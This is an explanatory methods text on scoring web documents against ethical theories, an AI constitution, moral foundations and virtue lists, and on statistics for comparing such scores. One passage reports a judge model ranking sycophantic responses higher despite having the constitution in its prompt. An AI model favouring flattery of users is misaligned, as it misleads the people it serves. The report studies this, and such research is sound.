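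Prompts built on ethical theories come closer to a rubric. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, had 12 open models reason from theories such as deontology, utilitarianism and care ethics, then choose one of two verdicts, such as "support" or "oppose", so the output is a label rather than a graded score. They also paired each theory with a system of values, such as moral foundations or Schwartz's theory, because they considered the two inseparable. Pairing may help accuracy (Schwartz's values with care ethics was one of the best combinations), but it would spoil a comparison of frameworks. A score from a prompt that combines moral foundations with deontology will agree with scores for each partly because the prompt contains both.

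Anyone who wants a document score for each theory will therefore probably have to write the rubric. With a consequentialist rubric, the judge assesses who is better or worse off because of the conduct in the text, compared with the other options. The text often omits the information needed to assess this. The nurse passage mentions the patients' pain but not what happened to her friend, so two judges with the same values could score it differently because they made different guesses about the friend.

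With a deontological rubric, the judge has to identify which duties, promises and rights applied and assess whether the person respected them, whatever the outcome. The text more often contains the relevant facts, since even a mention of a nurse identifies a role with duties. But duties can conflict, and if the rubric doesn't rank them, the judge has to decide which takes priority.

Under a virtue-ethical rubric, the judge scores character and motive. A man who gives to charity only to impress his boss might score well on consequences but badly on this rubric. The rubric overlaps so much with a virtue score that agreement between the two is weak evidence that separate frameworks converge.

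A judge could also rate the text's effect on its readers, instead of the conduct it describes or the writer's attitude. A clear guide to picking locks describes nobody's conduct, so a judge rating conduct has nothing to rate, but a consequentialist judge can still rate the guide's effects on readers. If judges applying different theories rate different things, their scores may disagree for that reason alone.

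For such texts, the scale needs a "not applicable" option. Without it, a bread recipe would score 0 on a scale from -2 to 2, the same as a text with strong considerations on both sides.

### Constitutions: one judgement or many

The simplest way to score responses against a constitution is to ask a judge one question about all its principles together. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) gives the judge a constitution and two responses to a user, and asks which response conforms better. The judge is told to ignore length, fluency and general helpfulness unless the constitution requires them, and may declare a tie. This method takes little compute and lets the judge weigh conflicting principles as the constitution directs, but the result doesn't show how the judge weighed them.

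A judge can also rate one text at a time, in which case the meaning of a score depends on how the rubric defines each point on the scale. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), a Qwen model scored how far responses were grounded in China's national constitution. A response gets 0 if it only mentions constitutional clauses mechanically, or if it refuses a harmful request without clearly connecting the refusal to constitutional principles. A text that breaches nothing can therefore get the lowest score, because the scale measures whether a text argues from the constitution rather than whether it complies with it.

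The alternative is to grade each principle separately. For *Reflect* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded responses against each principle of several constitutions, one of which had twelve principles, and the researchers recruited 50 people to check its grades. Separate grades show where a text falls short, but somebody then has to combine them. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), GPT-5.2 ranked the answers of five versions of a Llama model under each of 75 clauses. Five methods of combining the rankings put the versions in the same order. This agreement is reassuring for comparing models, because their results average over many questions. A single document has only one set of grades, so the method of combining them could matter much more.

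Separate grades can still depend on the overall impression. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes prompts for both overall and item-by-item judgments. The item-by-item prompts ask the model which of two texts follows each rule better, and allow "None" only if the rule can't apply to either. When uncertain, the model has to choose the text that "fits better overall". This instruction practically builds in a halo effect, because the model decides every doubtful item by its general impression.

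### Two scores from Claude's constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used both methods with the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models. They wanted people to be able to inspect and adjust the reward used to train language models.

Gaebler and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution into 329 rubric items, which they refined over several rounds. Each item has a definition, a quotation from the constitution, a scale with anchors, and notes for the grader. On the item about arguments for crossing an absolute prohibition, a response gets 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers slightly, and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive. Every item covers one behaviour in one direction. They split an item on political balance into two, for left-leaning and right-leaning arguments, because a single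 scale couldn't distinguish a response that developed both sides from one that developed neither.

The grader scores an item 0 when a response gives no occasion for the behaviour. On the item about prohibitions, a response gets 0 whether it resisted a clever argument or never met one. On an item about a good quality, 0 can mean that the response missed a chance to show it or had no chance to. The weighted sum is therefore near zero for a bread recipe, while long, eventful documents have more opportunities to score further from zero.

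Most items rarely came up in the experiments, so the team worked with 89 of them. They kept items whose scores varied at least as much as those of a yes-or-no item that applies 10% of the time, plus any they needed for their experiments. A corpus of web pages would need its own selection of items.

For the overall judgement, a model read the full constitution and picked the best of several responses to a prompt. It then picked the best of the remainder, and so on until it had ranked them all. The team used these rankings to set a weight β for each item, so that a response's total is

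r = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β₈₉φ₈₉

where φ is the response's score on an item. The fitted weights are those that make the observed rankings most probable, on the assumption that the chance of picking a response is proportional to e^r. The same model graded the items and did the ranking, so any errors it makes in both could raise the agreement between them.

Gaebler and colleagues do not report a correlation between the item totals and the overall rankings. Such a correlation would be hard to interpret for the responses used in the fitting, because the fitting pushes the totals towards the rankings. The researchers do compare the totals with five reward models that other developers had trained to predict which responses people prefer. For responses to harmful requests, the Spearman correlations were 0.35 to 0.45 when GPT-OSS 20B did the grading. When Gemma 3 12B or Qwen3 14B did the grading, the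 totals agreed with the reward models about as well as the reward models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower on the other tasks. These comparisons do not measure whether an item-by-item score matches an overall judgement.

One fitted weight suggests a conflict with the constitution, which discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The weight for sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Other things being equal, Gemma tended to rank a response higher if its own item grades marked the response as sycophantic, even though the constitution was in its prompt. A single weight among 89 overlapping items is weak evidence, but we clearly can't assume that an overall judgement follows every principle in the text. To address this, the team fitted a second version in which undesirable behaviours could not get positive weights.

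A constitution is easier to apply in clear cases. Minder and colleagues built a test from their own constitution, and a Qwen model with that constitution in its prompt chose the intended answer 98.3% of the time. The constitution determines the answers to those test questions, but many web pages raise no such question.

Some items also can't be applied to web pages. To detect sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues removed the user's opinion from the prompt, had the model answer again, and compared the two answers. This doesn't work for web pages because we can't have a web page's author rewrite it for a different reader. The amount of grading is another obstacle, since scoring a million documents on 89 items takes 89 million grades.

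### Where the principles come from

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies how training a model on one value affects the others. For this, the researchers needed a list of values from the same Anthropic constitution. The constitution is written in prose, so they started from 211 tenets that another team had extracted.

A language model then checked each tenet against three conditions: it had to describe a single, coherent behaviour; a reader had to be able to recognise that behaviour from one exchange between a user and a model; and a normal model would not refuse to produce the opposite, because the team needed examples of both. This left 106 tenets. The researchers removed four by hand for being too specific to Claude or Anthropic and three because bad examples were too hard to generate. They then merged or dropped duplicates,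 which left 66. Finally, a model reworded each tenet as a phrase of 10 to 25 words, leaving out company names and any balancing remarks that the source did not require.

The list suits its purpose but would make a poor filter for web text. The third condition removed the prohibitions on help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, because models refuse to write examples of such help. As a result, none of the 66 values directly covers a page of instructions for making a nerve agent. The list also leaves out balancing remarks. If a constitution requires candour tempered by tact, and the list has a separate item for each, somebody must restore the balance by weighting the items.

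Lists drawn from the same constitution have 211, 329 and 66 items. If every item has equal weight, a subject counts for more when the list's makers happened to split it into more items. About 60% of Gaebler and colleagues' items concern avoiding harm or being helpful, so an unweighted total would mostly reflect those two subjects.

Similar wording is also a poor guide to which items duplicate each other. Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with how far training a model on one value carried over to the other. Measures based on the model's internal activity reached 0.45. These figures come from model training and may not hold for document scores, so it would be sensible to check the correlations between items on the actual corpus before treating them as separate evidence.

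### EigenBench

Researchers can also use lists of criteria to rank language models. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) wrote short constitutions for universal kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, and had eight models judge one another's answers to questions from Reddit. A judge first comments on each of two answers separately, then chooses one or declares a tie on each criterion. It sees every pair in both orders, and if it prefers a different answer each time, the researchers record a tie.

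From about 30,000 comparisons per constitution, they estimated how much each judge favours each model's answers. These estimates form a table T, in which each row belongs to a judge and adds up to 1. A model's final score t_j is the average of its column, weighted by the judges' own scores:

t_j = Σ t_i T_ij

Judges whose own answers score well therefore get more weight, on the assumption that a kind model is better at judging kindness. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every trait.

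The result is a model's score over a thousand scenarios, not a score for any single text. The comparison procedure can be applied to web documents, but the weighting can't, because a web page can't judge other pages. A judge could compare pairs of pages on each criterion, in both orders, and a researcher could fit Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts. Ties would probably be common. The deep ecology scores were already less certain than the others because few of the Reddit questions were relevant to it, and a general web corpus contains even more irrelevant material.

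### Virtue words and virtue ratings

A writer can mention tradition without being virtuous, so the "virtue" lists in moral foundations dictionaries don't measure anyone's character. *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives* (2023) uses counts of these words to describe a whole Reddit post, while *Secret Keepers* (2024) treats them as possible clues to the writer's personal traits.

For some other word features, *Moral Sparks* scores each character separately. A program parses each sentence and collects the adjectives and adverbs that describe each character. It reverses the score if it finds a negation, and divides by the number of words describing that character. If a virtue list were scored this way, "My brother wasn't honest, but the nurse was brave" would count against the brother and for the nurse. The method still misses virtues that people show by what they do, as in the nurse passage,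 where no word calls her brave.

The VIA classification, which Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman published in 2004, is psychologists' most elaborate list of virtues. As *Does the Excellent Enactment of Highest Strengths Reveal Virtues?* explains, it has six broad virtues (wisdom and knowledge, courage, humanity, justice, temperance and transcendence) and 24 more specific character strengths. The criteria for a strength include being morally valued in its own right, not diminishing other people, and being stable over time and across situations. One document can rarely establish that stability, so a virtue rating of a text can at most measure the virtue displayed in it.

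*Co-occurrence Patterns of Character Strengths and Measured Core Virtues in German-Speaking Adults* describes the usual VIA instruments as questionnaires for adults and young people, and says researchers have also used ratings by people who know the person. Work with text has used different methods. In *The Experiences of Homeless Youth When Using Strengths Profiling*, young people listed their own strengths and explained what they meant. Researchers identified 217 different strengths and sorted 98% of them by hand into the 24 VIA categories. Bravery alone had 22 variants, including "confidence" and "mentally tough", so a program that looked only for the 24 official names would miss most of them.

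In 2020, Dandan Pang and colleagues also trained models to predict people's questionnaire results from their tweets. Both projects describe the author, one using self-descriptions and the other using inferences from language. There doesn't seem to be an established instrument for rating the 24 strengths shown in an arbitrary document.

A researcher who writes a virtue rubric has to specify whether it rates the author, the narrator or a character, since a decent author can write about a cruel narrator and a kind victim. The researcher also has to decide which strengths count. The VIA list includes curiosity and zest, so an enthusiastic blog about moths could score well on the average of all 24 strengths without touching on a moral question. Under a constitution, the same blog would probably get "not applicable".

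### One paragraph under three rubrics

The following invented paragraph gives all three kinds of judge something to do:

> The landlord never cashed my aunt's March rent cheque. She spent the money on winter coats for the two children downstairs, whose mother had just lost her job, and has kept quiet about it ever since. "He owns nine flats," she says. I love her for the coats, but I think she should have rung him.

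For each rubric below, the judge rates every item from -2 (clearly against it) to 2 (clearly in line with it), with 0 for a mixed case and "n/a" if the item doesn't apply to the paragraph. The total is the average of the items that apply. The ratings are illustrative, and a reasonable judge could differ on several. The last column rates the narrator's view that the aunt should have rung the landlord. For the virtue items, it rates the character the narrator shows in giving that view.

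| Rubric | Item | Aunt | Narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Does this leave the people affected better off than the other options? | 1 | 0 |
| | Does it respect duties, debts and rights, whatever the outcome? | -2 | 2 |
| | Would a good person with good motives do this? | 0 | 1 |
| | **Average** | **-0.33** | **1.00** |
| Constitution | Do not hide from people what they are entitled to know. | -2 | 2 |
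| | Protect people in a vulnerable position. | 2 | 1 |
| | Keep agreements and respect property. | -1 | 2 |
| | Avoid cruelty to animals. | n/a | n/a |
| | **Average** | **-0.33** | **1.67** |
| Virtue | Kindness | 2 | 1 |
| | Honesty | -2 | 2 |
| | Humility | 1 | n/a |
| | Bravery | n/a | n/a |
| | **Average** | **0.33** | **1.50** |

The aunt scores slightly better on the virtue rubric because it counts her silence twice, as concealment from the landlord and as modesty about the gift. A judge who gave one overall rating for the constitution might give a 1 if the coats seemed to matter more than the rent, but the rating alone would not show that reason.

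The rule for combining items also matters. If each rubric's total were its lowest rating, on the grounds that one serious breach is enough, the aunt would get -2 from all three and the frameworks would appear to agree perfectly. Different ways of handling "n/a" can reverse the order of two documents. Under the constitution, a page rated 2 for honesty and "n/a" on the other three items would outscore a page rated 2, 1, 1 and 2 if only applicable items were averaged (2 to 1.5). If "n/a" counted as 0, the first page would score lower (0.5 to 1.5).

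In this example, the scores depend more on which person is rated than on which framework is used. Every average is more than a point higher for the narrator than for the aunt, while the three frameworks never differ by more than 0.67 for the same person. If one team rated the aunt's virtues and another rated the narrator's view against the constitution, their scores would be far apart, and they could easily attribute the gap to the frameworks by mistake.

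## Choosing the documents and making the scores comparable

Rating different people in the same text can distort a comparison, and so can other early choices. Before calculating correlations, a researcher has to pick the documents, separate scores for moral content from scores for moral approval, turn each list of item scores into one number, and decide which results would count as agreement.

### Documents with no moral content

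People overestimate how often they talk about morality. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, used an app to record short snippets of 542 people's days, and trained students read all 50,961 transcripts. They found moral content in 4.7% of them, even counting general remarks that something was right or wrong. An automatic analysis of Facebook posts put the share at 2.2%. Other people, asked to estimate the share for their own conversations, guessed 21.5% on average.

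Moral content is much more common in political text than in snippets of talk. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) found that about half of 74,000 sentences from news articles and manifestos expressed at least one of the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. Part of the gap arises because the theory includes values that need not be moral, such as hedonism and power. A long web page is also more likely than a snippet of talk to contain something moral, so researchers need to measure the share of documents with moral content in their own corpus.

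If a presence score is 0 for 95% of documents, all of those documents tie. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, worked out how far this limits rho when the formula makes no correction for ties. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of zeros in the two scores, and there are no other ties, the highest possible value is

ρ_max = 1 − max(p₁, p₂)³

When 95% of the values are zero, even two identical scores would have a rho of only 1 − 0.95³ = 0.14. In one of the team's simulations, the average rho of 0.35 looks modest but was close to the maximum possible, 0.40.

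Most statistical software corrects for ties by giving tied documents the average of the ranks they occupy, then calculating Pearson's r on the ranks, so identical sets of scores have a correlation of 1. The maximum possible correlation is still below 1 if one instrument gives more zeros than the other. If one gives zero to 95% of documents and the other to 80%, the maximum is 0.54.

The correction also creates the opposite problem, because it can overstate agreement. If two instruments give 0 to the same 95% of documents and order the remaining 5% at random, their corrected rho is 0.999, although they agree only on which documents have moral content.

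Kendall's tau has several versions that treat ties differently. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compared them for automatic measures of translation quality, including one that used GPT-4 and gave tied scores to 47–70% of pairs. In the paper's example, people scored six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One measure gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets six wrong because it separates translations that people scored equally. The usual tie-corrected version, tau-b, is almost the same for both (0.78 and 0.77).

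Deutsch and colleagues prefer pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a measure correctly orders or correctly ties, which is 0.93 for the first measure and 0.60 for the second. But pairwise accuracy is misleading when nearly all scores in a corpus are zero. Two unrelated scores with 95% zeros each would match on about 82% of pairs, almost entirely because both tie them. The paper suggests also looking at ties and ordered pairs separately.

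For value scores, the simplest solution is to report both how far two instruments agree on which documents have any moral content and the rank correlation among documents that score above zero on both. The correlation leaves out documents that score above zero on only one instrument, so the report should also say how many there are.

Scarcity also makes sampling harder. At the rate in the recorded conversations, a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain only 47 with moral content. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) searched for moral words to build *The Moralization Corpus*, a German collection of 11,503 short passages, which suited their study of how people use such words to support demands. In a comparison of instruments, the same search would favour dictionaries, because every document would contain a listed word and a text that demands fairness in ordinary language might be missed.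 A fairer sample combines random documents with extra ones that at least one instrument scores highly. The researcher then weights the documents so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the corpus.

### One genre or many

A sample with little variation produces low correlations. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, discuss a study of 150 diabetic adults in which waist size and body mass index correlated at 0.85. The researchers divided the patients into bands by body mass index, found weak correlations in the middle bands, and concluded that the relation was weak for those patients. Bland and Altman divided another set of people in the same way, and the correlation fell in every band. This can happen even when the people in a band are not unusual, because they vary less than the whole group.

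If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, and the sample keeps only a fraction u of the original spread (the standard deviation) on one score, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If two approval scores correlate at r = 0.6 on a general web corpus, the correlation falls to r′ = 0.35 on a corpus with half the spread in approval. A corpus of charity appeals could easily have so little spread, since nearly every appeal asks people to help someone. The two scores might then seem to have little in common, even though they agree fairly well on the web.

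Mixing different genres has the opposite effect. Bland and Altman mention that shoe size and spelling ability correlate among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and spell better. Genre can play the part of age. Suppose that half the documents are recipes and half are sermons, and that two scores are completely unrelated within each half. If the sermons average d standard deviations higher on both scores, the correlation in the whole sample is

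r = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

For d = 3, that is 0.69. *Comprehensive analysis of correlation coefficients estimated from pooling heterogeneous microarray data* showed the same effect in simulated measurements of gene activity, where differences between the pooled groups' averages were enough to create a correlation.

Genres differ in which values they invoke and how many. In the moralising passages that Becker and colleagues collected, fairness was especially common in Wikipedia discussions, where editors argue about rules and equal treatment. Oppression was more common in non-fiction books, many of which dealt with war. If we pooled those genres, two fairness scores could correlate mainly because both are higher for Wikipedia discussions than for non-fiction books.

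A report should therefore give the correlation within each genre, the correlation across the whole sample, and the number of documents in each genre. The within-genre correlations show whether two scores agree about documents of the same kind, such as two sermons. The whole-sample correlation still matters to a developer who filters a mixed corpus, because a filter that removes tirades and keeps recipes may be all they need. Bland and Altman see no point in looking within categories of one of the two variables when the whole group shows a clear relation, but genre is a third variable, like age in their spelling example.

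In a genre with 30 documents, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about -0.07 to 0.60. With 400 documents, the range narrows to 0.21 to 0.39. If an instrument gives every recipe a 0, the correlation for recipes is undefined. Deutsch and colleagues found that evaluators usually drop such groups from the average, and that a translation measure's average could rise substantially if it produced more ties, because the hard groups were then dropped. A researcher who averages over genres should report how many genres were left out.

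It's also best to choose how to group the documents and which correlation coefficient to use before seeing the results. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) found that any two ways of calculating the correlation with human scores ranked the automatic measures differently, and the rankings differed more when the two ways also grouped the texts differently. How to adjust for document length is also best decided in advance, because longer documents have higher unadjusted dictionary counts.

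### Presence and approval

The next step is to separate presence scores from approval scores, which can be unrelated even when both are perfectly accurate. In this invented sample, presence runs from 0 to 4 and approval from -2 to 2:

| Document | Presence | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bus timetable | 0 | 0 |
| Thank-you letter to a carer | 2 | +1 |
| Joke about cheating a blind shopkeeper | 2 | -1 |
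| Sermon on forgiveness | 4 | +2 |
| Speech urging revenge on traitors' families | 4 | -2 |

The presence scores average 2.4 and the approval scores average 0. Multiplying each document's differences from these two averages gives 0, -0.4, 0.4, 3.2 and -3.2, which add up to 0. Pearson's r is therefore zero, and so are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. Yet without its sign, the approval score is always half the presence score, so presence perfectly predicts the strength of approval or disapproval.

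The correlation is zero because the sample is balanced. Without the joke and the speech it would be 1, and without the letter and the sermon it would be -1. A correlation between a dictionary score and a constitution score may therefore depend mostly on how many of the moral documents in the corpus score highly against the constitution.

Subtracting vice words from virtue words would let the dictionary score be negative too, but it would penalize documents for condemning harm. Suppose the dictionary lists "cruel" and "hurts" as vice words under harm. If it lists none of the other words, "Beating a dog is cruel, and anyone who hurts an animal should be ashamed" scores -2. If "loyal", "comrades" and "homeland" are all virtue words for loyalty, "Loyal comrades, defend the homeland!" scores +3, five points higher. A charity's reports on torture would get some of the lowest scores in any corpus,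 because they have to describe what the charity opposes.

More careful labelling doesn't solve this if the labels still record only the topic. Atari and colleagues give a Facebook post that calls dog fights sickening as an example of degradation, the vice side of purity. Their example of harm is a post arguing that it isn't wrong to punch a Nazi. The first writer condemns violence and the second defends it, but subtraction would count both posts as negative.

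Subtraction measures something closer to sentiment. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) distinguishes sentiment, which is whether a text is positive or negative, from stance, which is whether its author favours or opposes a particular target. One of its examples, "A foetus has rights too!", has no negative words, although the writer presumably opposes abortion.

A judge can label stance separately. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), one language model identifies which of Schwartz's values appear in a text, and a second scores each of those values +1 if the text endorses acting on it, -1 if it discourages this, and 0 if it discusses the value neutrally. Values that don't appear get the label "irrelevant" instead of a 0. Two human annotators agreed on these labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models' agreement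 with people was lower, at about 0.62 on 240 examples. Both figures may somewhat overstate agreement on stance, because they include the "irrelevant" label, and it is probably easier to see that a value is missing than to tell what a writer thinks of it.

Scoring a writer's stance towards a value, as well as the value's presence, can reverse the interpretation of a text. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes a study of Reddit that classified both. Writers in forums for vegans and for opponents of the monarchy had a strongly negative stance towards conformity. A presence score alone would have shown only that they often discuss it.

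However, some labels with two directions don't record stance. In the data that Yeste and Rosso used, annotators marked whether a text portrays each value as attained or constrained. A journalist who writes that a new law has restricted free speech portrays freedom as constrained, but probably values it highly. Yeste and Rosso followed earlier work and merged the two labels into one that records only whether a value is present, so their classifiers can't make even this distinction.

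Even with stance included, a moral foundations score isn't an approval score. Stance shows whether a text endorses loyalty, but someone still has to decide whether that is good, and moral foundations theory provides no basis for deciding. Adding the endorsements together assumes that more loyalty and more authority are always better, which is inconsistent with many constitutions. Comparing presence scores with each other and approval scores with each other is safer. A comparison between the two kinds should use the absolute value of the approval score.

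### From a profile to one number

Most instruments give a document a profile, meaning one score for each foundation, principle or virtue. The rule for reducing a profile to a single number can decide which document comes first. Here are invented ratings from -2 to 2, with "n/a" for principles that don't apply:

| Document | Honesty | Care | Fairness | Privacy | Sum | Average | Worst item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
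| Charity appeal that names a sick child | 2 | 2 | 2 | -1 | **5** | 1.25 | -1 |
| Advice column about a family quarrel | 2 | 2 | n/a | 0 | 4 | **1.33** | 0 |
| Short thank-you note | 1 | 1 | n/a | n/a | 2 | 1.00 | **1** |

The appeal has the highest sum, the column has the highest average, and the note has the highest minimum item score. Weights change the order again. If privacy counts three times as much as each other item, the weighted averages are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the note moves from last place to first.

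A sum rewards documents that touch on many principles, which tends to favour long ones. The worst-item rule instead scores each document by its lowest-rated item. Minder and colleagues used a version of this rule to test whether their models resisted harmful requests. They drew five answers to each request and counted an attack as successful if any answer was harmful. But the rule becomes less reliable as the list of items gets longer. If a judge wrongly gives the lowest rating to 1% of items, about 5% of documents will get an undeserved lowest score on a list of five items, and about 45% will on a list of 60.

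Adding up unweighted scores doesn't treat all items equally either, because items that vary more have more influence on the order. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) reports how 1,282 Norwegians answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Their answers formed two clusters. Care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67, but fairness and authority correlated at only 0.08. From these correlations and the spread of each score, we can calculate that a sum of all five would correlate at 0.84 with loyalty but only 0.57 with fairness. These data describe people's views, not documents, but in a corpus with a similar pattern, a "total morality" score would also mostly follow one cluster.

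The usual remedy is to standardise each item by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, but this works badly for rare items. If 20% of documents contain care and 1% contain sanctity, a document with care gets a standardised score of 2 on care, while a document with sanctity gets almost 10 on sanctity. A single mention of sanctity could then outweigh everything else in the document.

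Averages can also hide meaningless answers. Three of the six language models that Andersen and Dichas tested gave answers that barely depended on the question, yet their average scores looked close to human ones. The researchers caught this with two control questions that had obvious answers. For the models that passed, they measured the distance between each model's whole profile and the average human profile, accounting for how much people vary on each foundation and how the foundations correlate. This distance retains more information about the profile than a sum does, but it requires a reference profile, and there is no agreed ideal document to provide one.

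Where possible, a comparison should keep the separate item scores and report their correlations alongside the total. If it uses a total, it should report whether the result holds under at least one other rule for combining the item scores.

### Matching two lists of values

Comparing profiles item by item requires someone to decide which items correspond. Minder and colleagues had to do this to test whether their training had moved a model's priorities towards their constitution. They could rank each model's priorities among 16 values, such as privacy, care and creativity, but the values came from another team's set of moral dilemmas, and the constitution doesn't rank anything.

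Claude Fable 5, a language model, was given the constitution and definitions of the 16 values, and asked which values the constitution clearly prioritised or deprioritised. The top tier was protection, truthfulness, equal treatment and privacy. The bottom tier was adaptability, professionalism, learning and creativity, and the other eight values were in the middle. Values within a tier are not ordered, so the tiers settle the order of 80 of the 120 possible pairs: 32 between top and middle, 32 between middle and bottom, and 16 between top and bottom.

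The two models that had seen reflections from the start of training ordered 75% and 65% of those pairs in line with the constitution, compared with 28–32% for the other models. Chance would give 50%, and with only 16 values, none of these results differed significantly from it. Minder and colleagues tried other placements for the ambiguous values but acknowledge that the order is their own interpretation and that the mapping is "partially forced".

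The bottom tier shows why. Its four values are there because the constitution doesn't mention them, but an unmentioned value isn't necessarily unimportant. Perhaps nobody thought creativity needed a rule. Putting creativity last may be a reasonable guess when ranking a model's priorities, but it would be a mistake when scoring documents, because a page about watercolour technique would get a low score when it should get "n/a".

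Overlaps also cause problems. The list of 16 defines justice as both equitable treatment and adherence to established rules, so it overlaps with both fairness and authority in moral foundations theory. Equal treatment also overlaps with fairness. Sanctity has no obvious counterpart. Some items conflict, since a text that praises obedience to superiors scores high for authority but could breach an article on holding powerful people to account.

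A researcher can reduce this problem by having two people match the lists independently, letting them answer "no counterpart", and repeating the analysis with each person's matches. If the agreement between frameworks depends on whose matches we use, it is weak evidence about the frameworks.

### Predictions and five hard documents

Almost any correlation can look reasonable once the results are in. If rho is 0.5, a reader who hopes the frameworks agree can call it substantial, and a skeptic can point out how many documents the scores order differently. Writing down the expected correlations beforehand, with a range for each pair of scores and what would count as failure, addresses this problem.

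For a corpus with a balance of admirable and objectionable texts, one might predict that two presence scores for care should correlate above 0.6, and that presence and approval should correlate between -0.2 and 0.2. If the approval scores measure a single property, each pair should correlate above 0.7 both within and across genres. Matching items, such as care and kindness, should correlate more strongly than non-matching items, such as care and authority. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement and should allow for random error in both scores, but stating them lets anyone check whether the results met them.

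Charity appeals and racist tirades are easy cases, so they don't test these predictions well. The table below gives plausible predictions for five harder kinds of document, assuming every judge rates the writer's attitude rather than the attitudes of the people in the story.

| Document | Moral foundations (presence) | Ethics rubric | Constitution | Virtue rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment text for a violent militia | High, mostly loyalty | Negative | Negative | Mixed: bravery and loyalty, but also cruelty |
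| Court report of atrocities | High, mostly harm | n/a | n/a, or slightly positive for accuracy | n/a |
| Whistleblower's account | High for fairness, loyalty and authority | Positive on consequences, mixed on duties | Positive | Positive for honesty and courage, negative for loyalty |
| Encyclopedia entry on ethics | High for all five | n/a | n/a, or slightly positive for accuracy | n/a |
| Kind recipe page with no moral message | Near zero | n/a | n/a | Slightly positive for kindness |

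The recruitment text tests whether a score measures moral language rather than moral merit. A virtue rating may still be higher than the other approval scores, since militia members can be brave and devoted to one another. If a constitution score is also high, the judge is probably responding to the noble vocabulary.

A judge scoring the court report may penalise it for its subject. The reporter describes murder but doesn't defend it, so an approval score far below the encyclopedia entry's would suggest this problem. The instructions can help. In their prompt for judging answers to harmful requests, Minder and colleagues tell the judge to score whether an answer gives practical help towards the harm, not whether it mentions the topic, and warn that judges often get this wrong.

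The encyclopedia entry tests for the same confusion in a text that describes no atrocities. Becker and colleagues found that neutral uses of moral words outnumbered moralising ones in every genre they collected, and that language models often mistook one for the other. On a test set of 150 passages, the models labelled 59% as moralising, while the experts labelled 38% on average. Some of the gap arose because models reacted to words such as "duty" and "responsibility" in descriptions and quotations. The right figure is debatable, because the experts used a broader notion of moralising than the student annotators, who chose that label for 23–24%.

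The frameworks themselves are most likely to differ on the whistleblower's account. Minder and colleagues' constitution treats whistleblowing as a way to uphold accountability, but the account could score lower on a rubric that gives great weight to promises of confidentiality. If careful judges agree on what they are rating but still disagree on the scores, the reason is probably a difference in the frameworks' values rather than a flaw in the procedure.

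The recipe page tests how each instrument scores a document with little or no explicit moral content. If the writer reassures beginners and suggests taking a portion to a neighbour who has just come home from hospital, a virtue judge may give the page credit for warmth, while the other judges have nothing to assess.

Twenty documents of each kind, on different subjects and by different writers, would make a usable test set of 100. With only one of each, a judge might be reacting to some peculiarity of the text. The test set's results should stay separate from the main sample's, because hard documents are deliberately more common in the test set than in any real corpus, and mixing them in would change the correlations the main sample is meant to estimate.

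## Calculating convergence

In this invented example, a team chooses 400 web pages, writes down its predictions, and then scores the pages under all four frameworks, using a different scorer for each. One language model rates the pages against a constitution, another applies an ethics rubric, and trained readers rate the virtues shown. A classifier gives the moral foundations score, which is how far a page endorses care and fairness minus how far it rejects them, so that the team doesn't compare the presence of these values with approval of them.

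| Scores compared | Pearson's r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and ethics rubric | 0.56 | 0.49 to 0.62 |
| Constitution and virtue | 0.48 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| Ethics rubric and virtue | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Constitution and moral foundations | 0.40 | 0.31 to 0.48 |
| Ethics rubric and moral foundations | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| Virtue and moral foundations | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.39 |

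The confidence interval is the range of true correlations that are reasonably compatible with the sample. The calculation converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both results back to correlations. For r = 0.42, z is 0.448 and the margin is 0.098, so the interval is 0.34 to 0.50.

This formula assumes roughly normal scores and unrelated documents. The bootstrap makes fewer assumptions. It draws 400 pages at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates r. It does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. If many pages come from the same websites, it's better to draw whole websites, since pages from one site resemble each other.

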